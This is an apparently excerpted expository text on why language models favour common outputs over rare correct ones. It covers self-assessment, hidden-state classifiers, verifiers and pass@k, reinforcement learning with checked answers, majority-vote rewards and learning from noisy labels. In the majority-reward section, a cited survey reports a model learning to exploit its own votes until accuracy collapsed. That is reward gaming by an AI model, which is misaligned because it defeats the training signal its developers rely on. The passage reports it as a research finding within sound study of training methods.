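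A model's judgement of its own answer isn't independent of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues report that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, which makes judging them harder. Showing a model several of its other samples first improved its judgement, presumably because it then had alternatives to compare. They also found that the models were well calibrated on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and that larger ones did not do worse. In the 2021 result for written answers, by contrast, the largest models repeated more misconceptions. Having the true answer among the options may help, though multiple-choice questions can also give it away through surface cues.

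Newer models are still too confident in many wrong answers, as the 2025 tests with altered images and the 2026 SimpleQA tests with penalties showed.

Asking a model whether a sentence is acceptable also requires it to understand the request, so its answers can understate its ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In White and Arase's tests, a small model called Gemma-4-E4B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 78.3% of pairs with common words and 76.4% of pairs with very rare ones. When they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable, the figures were 56.4% and 49.4%, close to guessing.

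Reasoning models seem to be better judges. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below 0.5 on their historical questions and gave each one back to the model that had written it, as an option in a multiple-choice question. The reasoning models could typically identify their own answer as the weak one. But choosing between options is easier than judging an answer alone, so this is stronger evidence about how well they rank candidates than about how well they estimate P(True) for a single answer.

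### Reading the internal state

A model may compute information that does not appear in its output. As it processes a question and an answer, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict from these hidden states whether the answer was correct.

The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, manufacturers of products, record labels and authors of books. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer if none of the samples contained its exact wording. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with the same code as a BMW engine. The table gives scores from Gemma 2 9B.

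| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a scoring method, as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. In this example, this share is 3/8 when answers are scored by output probability, 5/8 by P(True) and 8/8 by the internal classifier.

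The ranking is perfect, but the scores would be poor estimates of correctness. "Volvo" is right but scores only 0.080, barely above "BMW Group". P(True) scores are too high instead: four of the six answers get more than 0.92, although two of those four are wrong.

Across all three models and four kinds of fact, the classifier ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's outputs. The relative gap averaged 40%, so if the best output-based score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the classifier would rank 70% correctly. The gap averaged 57% in Gemma and only 14% in Llama, where P(True) did much better than the other output-based scores. P(True) beat plain output probability in every case.

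In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but that answer scored higher than every wrong candidate when the researchers added it by hand. A stricter count, which also requires the answer's output probability to be below 1%, gives 7.2%. Better scoring could not have helped with these questions in practice, because the right answer was not among the samples.

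Training the classifier requires questions with reference answers. Its training set came from about 2,000 other questions. When the model's greedy answer matched the reference, the researchers used it as an example of a right answer, then sampled at a high temperature until they had a wrong answer to the same question. A second language model judged whether answers matched the reference. The researchers trained mostly on questions the model seemed able to answer, so that its hidden state was likely to contain the relevant information.

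This procedure has a drawback for rare correct outputs, because the right answers in training were all greedy choices and so were usually likely ones. The classifier could have done well by tracking probability, though its lead over output probability suggests that it learned more. Some of the lead may also come from the labels, since P(True) had no comparable training. If the answer key had contained a popular myth, the classifier would have learned to score the myth highly.

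Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the same four kinds of fact, so their results don't show how well such classifiers transfer to other kinds. Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer with a related classifier, which predicts, before a model answers a question, whether the answer will be correct. After training on trivia alone, it could partly separate the maths, code and story-completion questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. A developer could use such a score to rank questions in a new field, but not to apply a fixed confidence threshold.

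A method that reads hidden states may also detect the model's choice instead of the truth. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four small open models 2,256 questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer, Rana averaged the hidden states of the questions that received it. Late in the network, the nearest average matched the answer the model was about to give in 86% to 94% of cases. When the questions were grouped by their true answers instead, the nearest average matched the true answer in only 61% to 75% of cases. When a model was wrong, its hidden state mostly resembled those of other questions to which it gave the same wrong answer.

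Some trace of the right answer remained in "near misses", where a model failed the open question but chose correctly from four options. How close the hidden state was to the right answer's average distinguished near misses from other errors with scores of 0.75 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. The right answer's rank among the output probabilities did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82, which is less encouraging than the result in *Inside-Out*. This may be because Rana compared short lists of 10 to 24 answers with one wording each, so probability wasn't split among different wordings of the same answer. Both measures also require knowing the right answer in advance, so they can help diagnose errors but can't correct them.

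### Choosing among many samples

A verifier is a second model, trained separately, that takes a question and a finished answer and returns a score. It learns from examples labelled right or wrong. Because it only scores answers, a program can generate hundreds of candidates and return the one the verifier scores highest.

This can work only if at least one candidate is right. The measure of that is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, then

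pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones and work out how often a random group of k would miss them all:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers among 100 samples, pass@10 is about 19%.

Generating a right answer is a different task from finding it among the samples. For example, 1% of the samples for a question might be right, and a verifier might accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The program returns a random accepted answer, or any sample if the verifier accepts none.

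| Samples | At least one is right (pass@k) | The program returns a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.1% |

Further sampling stops helping because it doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are right. If 1% of sampled answers are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then 16.1% of accepted answers are right (0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05)), however many are sampled. For more than half of the accepted answers to be right, the verifier must accept fewer than about 1% of wrong answers, and this limit falls as right answers become rarer.

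An error rate of 5% is realistic for an automatic judge. Underwood and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether an answer was at least as good as a correct reference answer, and measured average rates of both false acceptance and false rejection below 5%. They used it this way only for question types on which it was generally successful.

*Inside-Out* measured the selection problem directly, using the internal classifier as the verifier. The table shows the three models' average accuracy with 1,000 samples per question.

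| How the program chose the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample at random | 13.3% |
| Greedy choice, no sampling | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest output probability | 22.3% |
| Highest classifier score | 23.7% |
| Highest classifier score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection | 44.3% |

A perfect selector's accuracy would equal pass@1,000. The classifier improved on greedy choice by 2.5 percentage points, out of a possible 23.1. Similarly, in the earlier translation experiments, 30 samples often contained a better translation than the one the program returned.

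A model can reach a high pass@k by guessing, though. Random guessing on questions with four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the right answers among their 1,000 samples were lucky guesses. If so, no scorer that relies on information stored in the model could have identified them, and only outside information would close the rest of the gap.

The simple calculation above also assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent. If the verifier and the model that writes the answers share a systematic error, the verifier will accept the same wrong answer every time, and that answer will be common among the samples. Choosing the highest-scoring answer can also make accuracy fall as the number of samples grows, because with more candidates there are more chances that a strange wrong answer receives an undeservedly high score.

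### Scorers trained on human judgement

Many verifiers learn from people's ratings, and people may also prefer what looks familiar. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of correct answers that sound familiar but 55% of those that sound odd, and 70% of wrong answers that sound familiar but 10% of those that sound odd. A verifier that learned these rates perfectly would score a wrong answer that sounds familiar at 0.70 and a correct one that sounds odd at 0.55. It would therefore bring back the preference for common outputs that it was supposed to correct.

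Hu and colleagues note that people's ratings of how acceptable a sentence is depend on both its grammar and how plausible its meaning is. A model's self-assessment similarly depends on opinion, since Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as an evaluation against accepted truth "according to humans".

Despite this objection, human ratings seem to be a much better guide to correctness than the frequencies of web text, at least for questions that an educated person can check. Raters can look up an answer, and a careful rater won't favour a myth because it appears on a million web pages. On TruthfulQA, the human participant was far more truthful than GPT-3, and InstructGPT, which was trained on human preferences, also did better than GPT-3.

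The difficulty is greatest when raters can't check an answer, as with specialist claims or unfamiliar styles. Underwood and colleagues had earlier found that readers could tell authentic historical passages from machine imitations when they saw them side by side, but couldn't necessarily rate a passage on its own. For the harder questions in *Chronologic*, they therefore compared each answer with several reference texts, including deliberately flawed ones. They also scored historical style separately from content, so that an answer couldn't earn marks for its facts by sounding as if it were written in 1870. For a date, a sum or a computer program, a developer can avoid much of the problem by using a record, a calculator or a set of tests to label answers, because how familiar an answer sounds doesn't affect these checks.

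## Training on checked answers

Picking the best of many samples doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the program has to generate hundreds of candidates again for the next question. Developers can also use the scores in training, so that the model gives correct answers a higher probability.

### Filtering, reweighting and labelling

The simplest method is to delete the wrong examples and train on the rest with the usual cross-entropy loss. Let c(y) be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The shares in the remaining data are

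f′(y) = f(y) · c(y) / Σ f(y′) · c(y′)

and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces them. This is the Bayes' rule calculation from the stop sign, applied to the training data instead of the finished model. Reweighting is a milder version in which c(y) can be any positive number, such as the weight of 199 on each full stop.

Filtering out wrong solutions doesn't change the proportions among the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 solutions to a problem include 90 that use a familiar method correctly, 10 that use an unusual method correctly and 900 that are wrong. After filtering, the unusual method makes up 10% of the solutions instead of 1%, but the familiar method is still nine times as common.

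Developers can also check a model's own answers, train it on the ones that pass and repeat the process. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) describes this method, called expert iteration, as the dominant way to train models that prove theorems. Repetition makes an imperfect check much more useful. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the model learns to match the distribution of accepted answers exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a starting probability of 1% rises to 16% after one round, 78% after two and 99% after three.

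Repetition doesn't help if the verifier always accepts one particular wrong answer. Each round then multiplies the odds of the right answer against that wrong answer by 0.95, so the wrong answer slowly gains.

A biased filter can also remove legitimate variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates repeated training on filtered outputs, using simple statistical distributions instead of text. The filter favoured outputs close to a limited set of reference examples. When each round's data replaced the previous data, the smallest group in the mixture disappeared at sample sizes of 100 and 300 and nearly disappeared at 500. Keeping the old data slowed the loss but did not prevent it.

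Labelling keeps the wrong examples but puts a tag such as "correct" or "incorrect" in front of each one. The tag becomes part of the input, so the model learns separate frequencies for each tag, and the user asks for an output tagged "correct". The wrong examples can still teach the model vocabulary and grammar. But the model also learns any mistakes in the tags. If a labeller wrongly approves 1% of the 995 rolling stops, about 10 of them get the "correct" tag along with the 5 full stops, and the model makes a full stop only about a third of the time when asked for correct driving.

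### Reinforcement learning with a checking program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at questions whose answers a program can check. A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the driving systems described earlier use.

For each question, the current model generates a group of G answers, usually with written reasoning. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs tests if the answer is computer code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The advantage Aᵢ is again the number of standard deviations by which an answer's reward exceeds the group's average. The parameters then move in the direction

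(1/G) Σ Aᵢ · ∇ ln p(yᵢ|x)

where ∇ ln p(yᵢ|x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of answer i fastest. (This is the simplified form that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.) Ordinary training on a recorded answer uses the same direction with a weight of 1. GRPO therefore resembles imitation of the model's own answers, except that the weights can be negative.

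The objective keeps the changes small by giving no further reward for increasing an answer's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, such as 20%. Many versions also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If a fraction m of the answers in the group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(m/(1 − m)).

| Correct answers among 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
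|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A lone correct answer gets the largest push in the table but, like the full stop, it has to appear in the group first.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 1%. A group of 8 samples contains at least one correct answer about 7.7% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. The model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. Eight groups of 8 have the same 47% chance of including a correct answer, but one correct answer in a single group of 64 has an advantage of +7.94, so for the same total number of samples it is reinforced three times as strongly as it would be in a group of 8.

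Sampling a rare correct answer once isn't enough to make it common. If each success multiplies the answer's probability by 1.2, it needs about 22 successes to go from 1% to 50%. With 8 samples per round, the first success takes about 13 rounds on average. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only 0.6% of rounds, even with 64 samples in each. Training on other questions can speed this up, because the parameters are shared and a method learned on an easier problem may carry over.

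Developers therefore try to avoid questions from which the model learns nothing. He and colleagues selected theorems that an earlier search had proved using a very large amount of compute, and they updated the model only on groups of answers with both successes and failures. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has enough of these mixed groups, which takes roughly three to six times as many samples per batch. *BroRL* (2025) argues for much larger groups. In its theory, answers outside the sample can lower the probability of correct ones, but this effect shrinks as the group grows. Its simulations showed no such losses at large group sizes.

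Penalties may also preserve rare answers better than rewards. According to *CoRPO* (2025), Zhu and colleagues found that only penalising wrong answers improved pass@k (the chance that at least one of k samples is correct) at every k they tested, while only rewarding correct answers reduced variety. This makes sense because probability taken from a wrong answer can go to any other answer, including correct ones the model hasn't sampled yet.

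### Does the training find new solutions?

RLVR makes models more accurate on their first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with many. The table shows one run of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, tested on competition problems outside its training set.

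| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a study by Yue and colleagues, training on checked answers nearly tripled first-attempt accuracy, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes the model sample existing solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions beat the base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model supplied those solutions, so the smaller model didn't have to discover them.

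A model given 256 attempts can reach some correct answers by lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on school arithmetic problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one answer with correct reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because it is very hard to guess code that passes a full set of tests.

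Wen and colleagues automated the stricter check with CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct, as judged by another language model over several readings. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 results are better evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

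Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of the model's attempts reason correctly. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. In a large group, correct reasoning has an average advantage of about +1.0 and faulty reasoning about −0.43, although the program checks only the final answer. The argument fails for questions where faulty reasoning succeeds more often than correct reasoning, and they acknowledge that training could then reinforce the faulty reasoning.

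This reply weakens the case against RLVR but does not settle it. The comparison covers one pair of models, and the automatic judge could accept bad reasoning in any of the 1,024 attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues also checked reasoning by hand and found that the base model had reasoned validly on most of the hard problems they examined.

Another reply was that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. ProRL's developers, who trained models with reinforcement learning for much longer and on varied tasks, reported new reasoning patterns. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models with thousands of attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes could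 be due to chance, but if the training had made no difference, gains and losses should have been roughly equal.

The same tests show how useful the training can be. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's first-attempt accuracy was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% while the starting model reached 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

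Wu and colleagues also compared DAPO with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same starting model and dataset. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). So further training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

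Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives every possible token some probability above zero, so strictly speaking the base model can produce any solution. In practice, it matters whether the solution would appear in a feasible number of samples. Suppose a solution requires eight steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so that all eight are right about once in 15,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 43% of the time. The training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but a solution that almost never appeared is now common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind, in which RLVR builds complex solutions out of simpler steps that the model can already perform.

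Experiments on combining skills give some support. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations that they hadn't seen in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on single problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. These are average accuracies, so they don't show how often the base models would have succeeded with many attempts. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that needed a new strategy.

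*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests how to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, RLVR improved pass@128 only when the original training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics tests often don't meet the first condition. The rare-answer calculation explains the second, because problems that are too hard produce only groups in which every answer scores zero.

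*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of others became unsolvable, which hid the gains in the overall score. When training used only problems the base model had failed in all 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The loss therefore seems to come partly from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

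Researchers can interpret the results differently even when both measures rise. Bangera and Gupta (*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, 2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still concluded that training only sharpened existing abilities, because planted reasoning mistakes became no easier to detect from the model's internal states. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent at the start of training and present at the end.

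As of 2026, the claim that RLVR never extends what a model can solve looks too strong. But the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured has appeared in many other models, and avoiding it requires choosing problems and methods carefully. The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, so results could differ for the largest commercial systems.

### Favouring correct answers that were already likely

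The formula gives two correct answers in a group the same advantage, however likely each one was. In practice, training may make only the likelier one more probable. He and colleagues found this while training a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Because the checker accepts only complete, valid proofs, incorrect rewards can't explain the result.

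Researchers used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model proved more of the test theorems than the starting model when allowed up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed several hundred. The researchers then ranked the attempts at each theorem by their original probability and checked which correct proofs had become more likely. Training had usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already the most likely, but almost never that of the rarest.

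Training that neglects rare correct proofs gives up most of the possible gain in success over many attempts. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct proof by 20%. If that probability starts at 1/2, the chance of success on one attempt rises by 10 percentage points, but the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts was already almost 100%. If it starts at 1/512, the chance of success on one attempt rises by only 0.04 points, while the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%.

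Nothing in the GRPO objective favours likely proofs. Andre He and colleagues suspect that the bias towards such proofs comes from how the optimiser updates the parameters, but they don't establish the mechanism. They found the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a very small network, so it isn't limited to theorem proving.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, takes a little away from the likelier correct answers:

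rᵢ = R(x, yᵢ) · (1 − β · (G − rankᵢ)/G)

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. The rank is 0 for the most likely answer in the group and rises as answers become less likely, and β is 0.25. If only the most likely and least likely proofs in a group of eight are valid, their rewards are 0.75 and about 0.97 respectively. Ordinary GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73, while the new reward gives them +1.42 and +2.00. A wrong proof still earns 0, however unlikely it is.

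The second remedy is to take more optimisation steps on each batch. The likely proofs reach the 20% limit first, and the remaining steps then train the model on the rarer ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved the first time they appeared.

| Version | Theorems solved | Gain over the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 7,707 | |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 | +153 |
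| Two steps per batch | 8,008 | +301 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 | +316 |
| Both remedies | 8,065 | +358 |

The unlikeliness reward also raised the success rate on the held-out theorems when the model had many attempts, but slightly lowered it with one or two attempts. All the modified versions had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a separate run with only that change didn't improve much on the starting model.

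In a larger run with both remedies, the model solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version. The lead over DeepSeek's version is within the reported uncertainty, and DeepSeek's version did slightly better on miniF2F, a standard test. The proofs were short, at most 512 tokens, and He and colleagues left open whether the method would help models that reason at length.

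### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Many questions have no answer key, so some developers use the model's majority answer instead, as in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes one version in which the model answers a question 16 times. Each sample that gives the most frequent answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

This reward trains the model in the wrong direction when the most common answer is wrong. For example, in a group of ten answers that matches the shares in the earlier question, three are right, five share one error and two share another.

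| Answer | Samples | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | +1.53 | −1 |
| Shared error | 5 | −0.65 | +1 |
| Other error | 2 | −0.65 | −1 |

The next group will probably contain more copies of the shared error, so that error is more likely to win again. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most probable answer drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is right. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature towards zero, but the change is now part of the model, so a user can't undo it with a decoding setting.

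Surprisingly, majority rewards often work nearly as well as an answer key. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at many questions together. Wrong majorities on unrelated questions push the parameters in different directions. If these errors have nothing in common, they largely cancel out across a large batch, while the pushes from correct majorities add up. In five models, the average update from majority rewards pointed in the same direction as the update from an answer key, within measurement error. The match held at each stage examined, but training with the answer key still produced better final results.

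The same explanation implies that this training is dangerous when the errors have something in common. If a driving model earned a reward for doing what most of its samples do at 1,000 different stop signs, most samples would roll through at nearly every sign. The errors would all push the model in the same direction, so a larger batch would not cancel them.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work by Shafayat and colleagues in which training with majority rewards improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own votes. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* found, in experiments on 64 multiple-choice questions, that a model generally needed a stronger incentive to explore to recover from collapse than to avoid it.

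*RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the accuracy of the most common answer fell almost linearly as its share of the votes shrank. Its method therefore also gives credit to less popular answers. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) lists other safeguards, including tools that check each attempt before its answer is counted. Unlike checking with a tool, ignoring narrow majorities brings in no outside evidence, so it offers little protection against an error that the model makes almost every time.

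### Human raters and typical text

For essays, advice and conversation, developers usually train on human preferences. Raters compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A preference for familiar-sounding answers can mislead a verifier, and in this training it also affects the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the chess researchers) reported such a preference in 2025 and named it typicality bias. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove this bias, because even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include it.

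The effect on the model follows from the usual training objective, which rewards good scores and penalises distance from the starting model. If q(y) is the starting probability, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is proportional to q(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the reward is the answer's real quality u(y) plus a typicality bonus, α ln q(y). The result is then proportional to

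q(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

For two answers of equal quality, this is the temperature formula with T = β/(α + β), so T is 0.5 when α equals β. The bonus also increases the advantage in quality that a rare correct answer needs. If the common error is favoured 199 to 1 and α equals β, the correct answer would have to beat it by 5.3β without the bonus and by 10.6β with it.

It is less clear how much of the sameness in models' writing comes from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu suggesting that preference training contributes. Fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, but later training on preferred and rejected answers reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning. The training data can also cause sameness. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about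 lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some model families lose most of their variety during fine-tuning and others during preference training, and that some models produce more varied text than the human text they should match. Typicality bias may therefore be one cause among several.

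The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, and a program draws one. In an example from the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user requests five jokes about coffee, and the model might assign a probability of 0.35 to the first and 0.25 to the second. The program can then return a joke that the model would rarely produce if asked for just one.

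A later paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), supports the idea that models can describe a varied distribution better than they can sample from it. When models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, more than 94% of the calls returned the same one. For some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as the alternative. Even at temperature 2, that ratio would be more than 1,000 to 1.

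Verbalized sampling works well for jokes and stories, where many different answers are good. For a factual question, it can recover a rare correct answer, but the listed probabilities may still reflect how common each answer is. For example, if the model is asked what share of the brain people use and lists "ten per cent" at 0.6 and "virtually all of it" at 0.3, a program that samples from the list will return the myth twice as often as the correct answer.

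## Telling rare correct behaviour from common errors without an answer key

Training on checked answers requires a way to check them. For many questions nobody has an answer key, and the learner has only a large set of records in which some outputs are common and others rare. A short proof shows that no method can pick out the rare correct outputs from these records without assuming something about how correct and incorrect outputs differ.

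### Two countries with the same records

Imagine two countries that use the same stop sign. In country A, the law requires a full stop. In country B, the law requires drivers to slow to walking pace, and a full stop on an empty road is an offence because it holds up traffic. Drivers behave identically in both countries, making a full stop on 5 of every 1,000 approaches and rolling through on the other 995.

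A learner receives the records from one of the two countries, without its name, and has to say which action is correct there. The records are the same in both countries, so the learner answers "full stop" with the same probability, a, in each. Its answer is right with probability a in country A and 1 − a in country B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one country the learner is right at most half the time.

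A larger model or a million more records would not change this. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because the records multiply the odds of country A against country B by P(records|A)/P(records|B). That ratio is 1, so the learner's odds stay the same.

A learner can break the tie by making an assumption. For example, if it assumes that most drivers obey the law, it will choose country B, which would be a mistake in the stop-sign example. Each method below makes a different assumption and fails where that assumption is false.

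### Random errors in the labels

One common assumption is that mistakes are random and affect fewer than half of the examples. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how much a learner can achieve under this assumption. They imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and labels each one a smuggler or not. Some labels may be wrong, because a search can miss a hidden package or find one that somebody planted on an innocent traveller. Each label has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the others.

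The official has a list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule gives the wrong verdict on a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its expected rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the labels at the rate η. As long as η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 26%. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the two rules disagree with 45% and 46%, so it takes far more examples to tell them apart. With 1,000 candidate rules and 20% of the labels wrong, about 5,900 labels are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a rule that misjudges at most 10% of travellers.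 With 45% wrong, about 212,000 are enough.

The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out that when exactly half of the labels are wrong, each label is a fair coin flip and gives no information about the rule. When the error rate η is above one half, the labels are informative again, but they fit the opposite rule equally well, with an error rate of 1 − η. This is the problem of the two countries, and Angluin and Laird exclude it by assumption. If we treat each driver's action as a label for what is correct, the error rate at the stop sign is 99.5%, and the method returns the wrong rule with high confidence.

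If errors are random and there are more than two possible labels, the right label can be identified without a majority, as long as it is the most frequent. This is also why a low temperature can remove scattered errors.

Whether errors are independent matters as much as how often they occur. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of problems, no algorithm can succeed if an adversary who chooses the most damaging errors controls a share of the examples as large as the target error rate. A learner that must be at least 90% accurate can therefore cope with random errors in 45% of its labels, but not with malicious ones in 10%. Shared misconceptions fall between the two, because nobody designs them to mislead a learner but they affect the same inputs every time.

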